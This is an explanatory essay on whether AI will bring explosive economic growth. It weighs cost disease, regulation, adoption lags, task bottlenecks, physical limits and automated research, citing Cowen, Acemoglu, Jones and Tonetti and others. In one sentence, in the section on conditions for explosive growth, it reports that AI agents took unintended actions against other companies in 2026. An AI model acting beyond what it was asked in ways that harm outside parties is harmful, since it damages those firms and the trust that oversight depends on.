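In his 2023 column, Cowen also considered a large increase in intelligence that has already happened. As South Korea, China and India developed, they brought a great many potential researchers and innovators into the world economy, yet American growth was higher on average in the 1960s than it has been recently. This is fairly good evidence that more talent somewhere in the world doesn't speed up growth at the technological frontier by much. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the extra workers could take jobs in every American firm, and the countries where the new talent did go to work grew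 very fast.

### When half the economy barely improves

In the January 2026 interview, Cowen put government, nonprofits, higher education and large parts of health care at around half of American GDP and called them "perpetually sluggish". This estimate makes it possible to calculate how much the other half would have to achieve. Suppose AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in the slow half. For AI to add one point to the whole economy, it has to add $x$ points to the fast half, where

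$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times x = 1$$

The answer is 1.9 points. If the fast half would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it now has to grow by 4.9%.

That seems possible for a few years. Diane Coyle notes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to overall American growth in the late 1990s. Sustaining it would be harder, because people may spend a smaller share of their income on the products of the fast half as those products get cheaper. A sector's growth counts towards GDP growth in proportion to its share of spending, so as that share shrinks, the sector has to grow faster to make the same contribution.

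| Fast sector's share of the economy | Extra growth it needs to add 0.5 points overall | To add 1 point | To raise growth from 2% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.9 points | 1.9 points | 56 points |
| One third | 1.3 | 2.8 | 84 |
| One quarter | 1.7 | 3.7 | 112 |
| One tenth | 4.1 | 9.1 | 279 |

Cowen's forecast doesn't require much growth in the fast half of the economy, whereas explosive growth requires that half to grow by more than 50% a year or the slow half to speed up. But cost disease alone doesn't rule out explosive growth, because products that get cheaper can still take a larger share of spending if people buy enough more of them. Potlogea and Ho also point out that GATE, Epoch AI's model, allows for cost disease and still produces very fast growth, partly because AI in the model, once capable enough, can take over work in a hospital or a ministry as easily as anywhere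 else. Cowen argues that these institutions will fail to use AI for work it can already do.

### Industries that wait for permission

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado asks what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He starts from Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The commercial internet and the smartphone have arrived since then, but American total factor productivity (TFP) has still grown slowly, except for a spurt between 1995 and 2005. Dourado thinks growth was slow because computers did nothing about the main obstacles in the largest industries.

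Housing is scarce mostly because of rules about what people may build on their land. Dourado once expected the internet to break up the cartel of estate agents, but it didn't. Regulation holds back new energy and transport projects more than any lack of technology does. In medicine, AI would help most by making it cheaper to bring drugs to market. But the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and Dourado blames most of the increase on the industry's dysfunction. He does expect AI to transform the production of text, images and video, but the media account for perhaps 2% of world output.

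As a teenager with Windows 98 and a dial-up modem, Dourado watched a clip of a surfer at about one frame per second and decided that online video would never work. He was completely wrong about the technology, but he thinks he would have been right to say that online video would never contribute much to economic growth.

The argument explains why progress economists keep working on zoning and permits even when they are excited about AI: how much AI is worth may depend on those reforms. But the argument also depends on the rules staying as they are. A bad rule does more harm when it blocks a better technology, so AI could increase the pressure to change it, and a country that loosened its rules first would show others the benefits of doing the same.

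A commenter in *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, an online discussion of the essay, replied that a single industry might be enough to speed up growth. If semiconductor production grew by 30% a year, it could become the main source of faster growth by about 2040, and at 100% a year by about 2030. The commenter imagined people using the chips for personal assistants, therapists and yoga instructors, but admitted that most investors seemed to consider such growth too unusual to think about. Such growth would also require total spending on computing to keep rising as each chip did more for less money, so the reply works only if cost disease doesn't affect chips.

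### Two results from one formula

Other economists calculate their forecasts from studies of what AI does at work. Daron Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which says roughly that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. If AI makes tasks worth 5% of GDP 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5%. For AI as a whole, the formula is

$$\text{TFP gain over ten years} = E \times P \times S \times L$$

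$E$ is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with, and $P$ is the share of those tasks for which using AI would be profitable. $S$ is the average saving in labour costs. $L$ is labour's share of the value of these tasks, which matters because AI is assumed to save only on labour. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs.

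| Input | Acemoglu | Product so far | Aghion and Bunel | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E$: share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| $P$: share where AI pays | 23% | 4.6% | 50% | 30% |
| $S$: saving in labour costs | 27% | 1.24% | 40% | 12% |
| $L$: labour's share | 53.5% | 0.66% | 57% | 6.84% |
| TFP gain per year | | 0.07 points | | 0.68 points |

Each input differs by a factor of three at most, but together the differences make the second result about ten times the first. With 57% in the last row, Acemoglu's total would be 0.71%, the figure given in most discussions of his paper.

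The largest disagreement is about which tasks AI can affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of whether language models could greatly shorten the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel instead used a study of the abilities that jobs require, which put the share at about 60% in the United States. To estimate how many of these tasks would be profitable to automate, Acemoglu used research on computer vision, which found that at current costs American firms would save money in only 23% of suitable tasks. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about half within a decade. If costs fell by 50% a year, it would reach about 80%. Both sides based their estimates of the savings on experiments with analysts and customer-service workers, but Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers became 55.8% more productive. Acemoglu had left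 it out because he considered the task too narrow.

Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by using the lowest and highest plausible value for each input. Acemoglu reduced his own estimate further, to less than 0.55% over ten years. He argues that the experiments tested easy tasks, where it is clear whether the work is right. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives diagnosing a patient's cough and teaching a class of teenagers as examples of hard ones. Acemoglu expects AI at best to imitate average human performance at such tasks, because it has no clear measure of success to learn from.

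Even Cowen thinks Acemoglu's estimate is too low. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he wrote that a gain of 0.71 percentage points would be plausible for one year, but Acemoglu meant the total over a decade. The experiments are also out of date. They tested tools from early 2023 or before, which mostly answered one request at a time. Current models carry out long pieces of work by themselves, which should raise the share of exposed tasks and probably the savings as well.

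*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu's paper promises to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones, above all those on research. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could make discoveries by spending money on computing. Aghion and Bunel accept that leaving out research makes their own figure too low. They add that it could also be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that new competitors need.

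The formula gives modest results even with very optimistic inputs. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues. In the most extreme one, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60% of cases, and it cuts costs by about 55% each time. The MIT Stone Center calculates that this adds about 2.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, averaged over six years. GDP growth in the same scenario reaches about 15% a year. The two figures differ because TFP leaves out growth from investment and a six-year average can hide an acceleration at the end. A low TFP forecast therefore doesn't rule out much higher GDP growth.

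Most other near-term estimates are closer to Aghion and Bunel's than to Acemoglu's. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the gains in 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP over the next decade, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. The OECD estimates reported by Conversable Economist are 0.2 to 0.4 points of yearly labour productivity growth if firms adopt AI slowly, and up to 1.3 points if AI gains new abilities and spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

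Acemoglu is concerned about AI despite his low forecast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, lists him among more than 200 people who signed an open letter in July 2026. They urged governments to prioritise research on AI's economic effects and to build guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

### From invention to use

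Electricity is the usual example of slow adoption. Early twentieth-century factories were still laid out like water mills, with one central shaft turning all the machines, and similar machines had to stand side by side along it. Connecting the shaft to a dynamo changed little. In the 1910s, wiring and small electric motors let each machine run independently of the shaft, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line possible. Aghion and Bunel put the delay between the invention and its productivity gains at about thirty years, and Cowen at up to forty. Cowen expects AI to spread faster, but says that anyone who reads this history will become more realistic.

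When the gains came, they were temporary. European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War, 3.1% from 1921 to 1932 and 1.4% for the rest of the 1930s. In the United States, computers and the internet raised the rate from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007, before it fell to 1%. Aghion and Bunel use these increases of 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points as another forecast for AI. They expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, although AI's help with research could raise growth permanently.

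The same history can also support a forecast of faster growth soon. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so a thirty-year delay would end in the mid-2020s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, it would end in the 2050s. The length of past delays is therefore little help in predicting when growth will speed up unless people agree on when AI was invented.

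Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why productivity can look weak while a technology is spreading. A firm whose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year might move ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, which reduces output to $9 million. Measured output per worker falls from $100,000 to $90,000, because statistics rarely count new procedures and retrained staff as investment. When the redesign later raises the 100 workers' output to $12 million, measured output per worker rises to $120,000. The economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because the dip and later rise look like a J on a graph.

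Brynjolfsson thought in early 2026 that the rise had begun. He told Fortune (2026) that American productivity had grown by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade, and that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He cautioned that several more periods of growth were needed to confirm the trend. The J-curve is hard to test over a few years because supporters can attribute weak productivity to ongoing investment and strong productivity to the returns on it.

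Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based a general view of AI on how earlier technologies were adopted in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate four stages that people often treat as one. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a tool that searches case law. Next, a law firm adopts the tool. Finally, the tool spreads through the profession, which may require firms, courts and the law to change. Test scores measure progress in the invention stage, and the later stages can take decades even if the scores rise every month.

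Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that the medical-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent success came from cases that doctors had already noticed. Failures like this give hospitals good reasons to test AI slowly.

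In *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future", in Chinese translation), Charles Jones (2026) describes outcomes ranging from AI as "normal technology" to greatly accelerated growth. He expects the next 25 to 30 years to fall between the two. His work with Christopher Tonetti suggests that growth could eventually pass 5% a year if AI automates nearly everything.

The delays could be much shorter for AI than for electricity, because AI can do some of the complementary work that causes the dip in the J-curve. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and train the staff, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign a factory. Coey adds in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at whatever task was holding up the rest. Some growth models leave this out because they assume that new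 ideas improve all tasks generically. AI can help less when the delay comes from a dispute over who will lose authority or who is responsible when a patient dies.

Existing firms might not have to reorganise if new ones replace them. A factory owner with a working central shaft had good reason to keep it, while someone building a new plant could plan for electric motors from the start. Similarly, a new company could use AI for most of its work and never create the departments that older companies struggle to change. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports an argument by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors that the timing of AI's effects may depend on when AI becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within a firm. Companies made up mostly of AI would need AI that can coordinate work.

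New firms are a good answer to the J-curve argument but a weaker one to Cowen and Dourado's. Start-ups can easily enter software or marketing, but they can't replace a drug regulator or a planning office, and a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one.

### Growth without the explosion

By September 2026 it had become hard to argue that AI would disappoint as a technology, but some economists still doubted that it would bring explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They say the uncertainty is enormous and this isn't a forecast. Growth of 4–5% would be more than twice today's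 American rate, and the increase would be at least four times the one Cowen expects.

Moll and Imas agree with Davidson about the theory, and get explosive growth from an ordinary textbook model with settings that look harmless. Their objection is that such models make five assumptions about the world, all of which would have to hold:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that AI automates.
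3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

Even some people in AI companies doubt that automation will spread so quickly. Nolan reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

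The assumption about spending extends the cost-disease argument to everything people want that AI can't fully produce, such as land or a service that customers want from a human being. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of coffee, which machines can already pour. Baristas in Washington still earn about $17 an hour plus tips, because customers there are rich enough to pay for a person. Moll and Imas also include "messy jobs", which combine many loosely defined tasks that an employer can't easily hand over to AI one at a time. Owens's *Take the messy job* (2026) describes a book by three economists which argues that the messiest jobs, not the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI.

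One worry is that automation could raise output while taking away the wages many people would need to buy it. Anthropic's model doesn't account for this possibility, because it calculates GDP only from what the economy can produce. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes a related problem in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*. Large-scale automation would shift more of the economy's output from consumption to investment, so the companies developing AI might face a shrinking consumer market and earn too little to continue. Coyle complains that economists rarely ask what the extra output would be for.

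A shortage of buyers seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it. One person's spending is another's income, so someone could afford the output, even if mainly the owners of the machines. New data centres and factories also count towards GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation, which doubts that growth will reach 30%, accepts that demand matches supply in the long run and that governments can make up for temporary shortfalls. It even expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress accelerates rapidly. But it expects AI to reach different parts of the economy at different times, in overlapping waves that together raise growth for a while.

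The assumption about cyber incidents links AI's dangers to slower growth. AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken unintended actions against other companies in 2026, and Nolan suggests that the loss of trust could slow adoption. Someone might therefore forecast slow growth because they think AI is dangerous, so a low forecast doesn't show that they are unworried about AI.

The five conditions for explosive growth aren't independent, since AI that could automate research would probably also be good at helping firms adopt it and at defending computers. Multiplying their probabilities therefore makes explosive growth look too unlikely. If each condition had a 70% chance, for example, the result would be about 17%. The fifth condition also isn't strictly necessary, because growth in GATE becomes explosive without it.

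Moll and Imas suspect that so many people at AI companies expect double-digit growth because they see rapid change in their own industry and assume the rest of the economy will follow. Moll compares this to the German gas crisis of 2022, when people in the affected industries made the same mistake. Economists could be making the opposite mistake, since they mostly study technologies that couldn't do a worker's whole job.

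Moll has bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. But he and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, and Davidson gave a probability of about 30% for explosive growth at any time this century. Someone could accept both forecasts by expecting slow adoption first and explosive growth several decades later.

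## How far tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth

Slow adoption would delay AI's effect on growth, but work that AI can't do could hold growth back even after every firm had adopted AI. Economists call such work a weak link, or bottleneck. Its importance is the first point of disagreement about growth among people who agree that AI will become very capable. Some think a few remaining human tasks would keep growth slow across the whole economy. Others think those tasks matter less than they seem to, or won't remain human for long.

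### The weak-link model

Suppose a firm needs drawings and bricklaying to build houses. If AI produced unlimited free drawings, the firm would save on architects and perhaps avoid some mistakes on site, but it would still need someone to lay the bricks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra drawings can make up for a shortage of bricklayers. If σ is zero, the firm needs the two in fixed proportions and extra drawings are worthless. If σ is 1 or more, enough drawings could raise output without limit even if the number of bricklayers never changed.

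Let $A$ and $B$ be the amounts of the two tasks and $Y$ the output. Then

$$Y^{-\rho} = aA^{-\rho} + bB^{-\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that set the weight of each task. The equation is simplest when σ is 0.5, because $\rho$ is then 1. With both weights also at 1, it becomes $1/Y = 1/A + 1/B$. If $A$ and $B$ are both 2, $Y$ is 1. If $A$ becomes infinite, $1/A$ disappears and $Y$ rises to 2, but it can't rise further until $B$ does. If $B$ falls to zero, so does $Y$, however large $A$ is. The same holds for every σ below 1, which is why economists call all the tasks in such a model essential.

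The equation also shows how much an economy gains from making one task free and unlimited. In competitive markets, a task's share of spending equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. If task $A$ has a share $s$, the term for $B$ makes up the remaining $1-s$. An infinite $A$ removes the first term, so the new output satisfies $Y_{\text{new}}^{-\rho} = (1-s)\,Y^{-\rho}$, and therefore

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

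*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this formula to software, about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP. Assuming half of that pays for cognitive work, $s$ is one third. The last row of the table adds an economy in which AI does everything except work worth 5% of GDP.

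| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of GDP | Output at σ = 0.3 (today = 1) | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but 5% of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

When σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited cognitive labour makes the economy only 19% larger. An economy growing at 30% a year would grow that much in eight months. When σ is 0.75, unlimited cognitive labour more than triples output. In the last row, two people who agree completely about what AI can do could produce estimates of output that differ by a factor of more than two thousand, just because they chose different values of σ.

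The formula also holds the amount of other work fixed, as if people who lost cognitive jobs did nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of people in those jobs would double, and at σ = 0.3 output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. This is an upper limit, since accountants can't quickly become electricians. Whether people move to other work matters more when AI takes over a larger share of the economy. With σ at 0.5 and AI infinitely productive at half of the economy, output would double if the freed workers and machines stayed idle and quadruple if they all moved to the other half. Davidson arrived at a fourfold gain for half of all tasks, so this may partly explain why Benjamin Jones's figure was so much lower.

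Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly, but economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, which they treat as upper limits on σ because the estimates include firms' freedom to give more tasks to machines, and σ does not.

The history of computers gives some indirect support for a low value. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, that share should have risen. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that households spend many times more on housing, transport or restaurant meals than on computers and software. But people had to operate these computers, so their history is good evidence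 about AI used as a tool but weaker evidence about AI that does the whole job.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti wanted to base their forecasts on what automation has done so far. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore switches to a machine at the moment when the two cost the same, which means that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the person doesn't. For TFP, this gives

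$$\text{TFP growth} = b + s_K\,(m - l)$$

Here $m$ and $l$ are the yearly rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. The baseline $b$ is the growth that would remain if machines improved no faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti applied this to American private business from 1950 to 2023, to farming over nearly the same period, and to four industries from 1987 to 2017. Government statistics supply most of the numbers, but no agency records what share of tasks machines perform. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and to judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. According to its answers, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still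 did.

For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti must also assume that the tasks firms automate at any given time use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that stay human. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks that people find hard. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long calculations. People are slow and therefore expensive at such calculations, so machines should take them over first. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these data.

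In private business, labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them. At σ = 0.3, this accounts for 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, of the growth, which leaves about −0.1% for the baseline. So nearly all of the 1.2% yearly growth in total factor productivity must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

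Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth, even if the machines already in use had kept improving. Those machines would have worked on tasks that were no longer scarce, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%. By this account, giving machines more kinds of work matters as much as improving them.

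The exact percentage deserves little confidence. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". In the March draft, where Jones and Tonetti caution that the numbers may change, the estimate is 87%. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and exceeds 100% if σ is 0.5, implying that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If the true automation rate was only half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points, and the case for automation as the main source of growth would mostly disappear. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic".

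### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Automation raises output, some of which funds research, and the resulting ideas make further automation possible. In the first of two versions, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

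In the first version, growth rises slowly, reaching only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the second, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As with Roodman's curve, the infinity isn't meant literally. The second version also starts from faster growth, 4.2% in 2020, which is about twice the American average.

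These figures have changed too. In Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the slides for a talk in May, growth in the fast version reaches 13% a year by 2040. According to Moll and Imas, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. The fast version falls within that range, though perhaps later than he has in mind. The National Bureau of Economic Research published Jones and Tonetti's paper in November. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June to work at Anthropic.

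Jones and Tonetti repeated both simulations with different assumptions about the last human tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, then however good they become at the rest, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. In the main case, which lies between these two, people always do some tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero.

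In the slow simulation, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so whether every human task is eventually automated has almost no effect on growth this century. In the fast simulation, it matters by the 2050s.

What happens in the main case depends on how strongly automation feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with

$$\Phi \approx \frac{l + x/(1-\sigma)}{g}$$

where $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and $g$ is the growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if $\Phi$ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below. The fast version has a $\Phi$ of about 2. With $l$ at 0.5%, $x$ at 1.7% and $g$ at 3%, the slow version comes out almost exactly at 1, and the full calculation gives 0.95. Even the slow version then has a long-run growth rate of 19% a year, but it takes so long to get there that hardly anything happens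 in the lifetime of people now alive.

With σ at 0.5, the same formula gives a $\Phi$ of 1.3, so the slow version would eventually explode as well. With σ at 0.2, the value that the blog Bayesian Investor attributes to the paper, $\Phi$ is about 0.9 and growth settles at 7%. Whether growth explodes in the long run therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured directly. σ has much less effect in the first few decades, when growth is slow regardless because machines take over few new tasks each year.

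### Will the last human tasks fall together?

The critics mostly accept the algebra but doubt that the past is a good guide to the future pace of automation. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model on decades in which AI did very little, and that the parameters it treats as fixed may change. For example, AI might help scientists combine earlier findings, so that new ideas would get harder to find more slowly. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way to do any task. Investment would increase their number directly, and they could relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour that holds back growth in the model.

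In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace a person completely at any task once they are good enough, so the model has room for digital workers. In the slow simulation, machines take over a few tasks at a time, and each remaining task is harder for them than the last. Digital workers, meaning AI systems that learn new work as a person does, would change that sequence and might take over many of the remaining tasks within a few years.

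Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for at least several decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Its author thinks robots' software has nearly caught up with people's ability to learn, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. Once machines do all the work that matters for growth, a low σ between human and machine tasks no longer slows growth. The author believes the original model would produce explosive growth under these assumptions.

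The two forecasts differ mainly in when general-purpose robots arrive, and experience favours the later date. In 2005, self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. More than twenty years later, Jones still uses them as an example of how long the last difficulties take to solve. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of the job, so better software makes a radiologist more valuable. He expects AI to take over the whole of a driver's job, however, and push drivers' wages down.

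Optimists dismiss both examples because they involve systems built for a single purpose. Bayesian Investor argues that AI began to transfer what it learned from one task to another about a decade ago, and that the statistics Jones and Tonetti use end too early to show this. That is a fair criticism of the slow simulation. But most of the evidence for such transfer comes from cognitive tasks, and the claim that it extends to physical work such as wiring a house is a prediction. Because cognitive tasks alone add only 19% to output at σ = 0.3 in the table, the case for explosive growth with a low σ depends heavily on robots.

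An economy might also get around weak links without automating them, if people shift their spending from products that need scarce human work to products that don't. A surgeon can't operate without an anaesthetist, but a family that finds surgery expensive can buy more of other things instead. The economy as a whole could therefore be more flexible than any single firm. Jones and Tonetti may understate this flexibility because they treat the economy as one large production process. They also tried a version in which inventors create new kinds of goods and found that many of its predictions were the same, though they think it needs more research. So far, cost disease has mostly shifted spending toward products that need scarce human work, even as food and computers became cheap. Anyone who expects cheap AI to reverse this needs to explain why its effect would be different.

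*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. Both results assume that AI automates tasks quickly, which neither model can show will happen.

### Energy, land and construction

Robots that could do all human work would still need power, materials and somewhere to operate. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) criticise both slow-growth models and forecasts of explosive growth for ignoring that AI can expand as fast as computing does, while buildings, machines and the human workforce can't.

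Physical resources mainly limit how large an economy can get, and that limit may be far off. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Solar panels in sunny places average roughly 40 watts per square metre, so panels covering an area about the size of Spain could supply all of it. If energy use grew in line with output, a tenfold larger economy would need panels on about 3% of the world's land, and a hundredfold larger one would need about a third of it. At 30% annual growth, the economy would be ten times larger in nine years and a hundred times larger in eighteen. Better efficiency or nuclear power would allow it to grow further. Energy therefore seems unlikely to prevent explosive growth from starting, but quite likely to limit how long it lasts. This roughly agrees with Erdil and Besiroglu, who thought the economy had room to grow about a hundredfold.

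Building all this in time looks harder. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with $2.50 of capital, such as buildings and machines, for every dollar of yearly output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. Growth of 3% then requires investing 20% of output. Growth of 30% would require investing 87.5%, leaving people an eighth of output to live on. Each dollar of capital would have to produce more than four times as much as it does now to reach 30% growth at today's investment rate.

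Some of that increase could come from robots keeping factories and building sites running day and night. If this tripled the output from each dollar of capital without wearing it out any faster, the same investment would support growth of 19% a year. But much of the capital stock is houses, roads and pipes, which people already use around the clock or which wouldn't produce more if robots worked at night. AI workers that run on computers need less capital of this kind, which is one reason models in which most work is digital reach 30% growth more easily.

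Delays in construction would also matter more the faster the economy grew. If a power line takes ten years to plan and build, then at 30% annual growth the economy would be about fourteen times as large when the line opened as when planning began. Robots could shorten the building work, but they would have less effect on the years that projects spend waiting for permits, which is the obstacle Dourado described.

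Land is the best example of an input that no machine can produce. Conversable Economist includes it among the limits that would remain even if AI made software free. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth, $r + \beta > 1$, allows fixed inputs a weight of up to 32% in production when $r$ is 0.32, which seems like plenty for land if its weight stays constant, as the condition assumes. But if σ between land and everything else is below 1, land takes a growing share of income as other things become plentiful, and the last row of the table applies to land as well. With a share of 5% and σ at 0.3, land would limit output to 3.6 times its present level. With σ at 0.75, the limit would be so high that other shortages would come first. People have so far economised on land by building upwards and growing more food per acre, so 0.3 seems too pessimistic. As with human tasks, though,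 nobody knows what σ would be in an economy a hundred times larger.

### Services people want from other people

People may keep some jobs because customers prefer to have a person do them. Jones suggests that in a much richer world people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as art, music and sport. For example, crowds might not go to Wimbledon to watch machines, even if the machines played perfect tennis.

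Such preferences would slow measured growth by changing what people spend their money on, even though they wouldn't stop a factory from making more robots. Suppose that 5% of spending goes to services that only humans can provide, that the supply of these services never increases, and that everything else grows by 30% a year. With σ at 0.5, the human services account for half of all spending after 11 years. The economy is ten times larger by then, but its growth rate has halved to 15%. With σ at 0.3, the same thing happens in under five years, when the economy is only 2.7 times its original size.

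But the supply would probably increase, because machines would have taken over everyone else's job. If 5% of workers provided these services at first, up to twenty times as many people could eventually do so. The limit on output in the table's last row would then rise twentyfold, to 72 times today's output for σ = 0.3 and 400 times for σ = 0.5. A preference for human service would therefore be more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it, unless people wanted services from a particular few, such as the world's best tennis players.

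## Whether automating research can overcome the bottlenecks

If a few human tasks hold growth back, AI might help invent machines to do them. For example, automated researchers could speed up work on robots until robots could rewire old buildings, then turn to the next task holding up growth. The second main disagreement between people who expect explosive growth and those who don't is whether this could happen quickly.

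Those who think automating research could overcome the bottlenecks expect AI to take over AI research first, so that each generation of systems helps to build a better one. The better systems would then do research in every other field, and their discoveries would raise output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write that many inventions boost productivity growth only temporarily, but that an "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, affects growth for much longer because it makes research itself more efficient. They see suggestive evidence that generative AI will have such lasting effects. Sceptics reply that research has slow steps of its own, which more AI reasoning won't remove.

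### When the loop accelerates

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Each improvement lets the same chips do more research, which leads to further improvements. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research done more than doubles the efficiency of the automated researchers, and slows down if their efficiency less than doubles.

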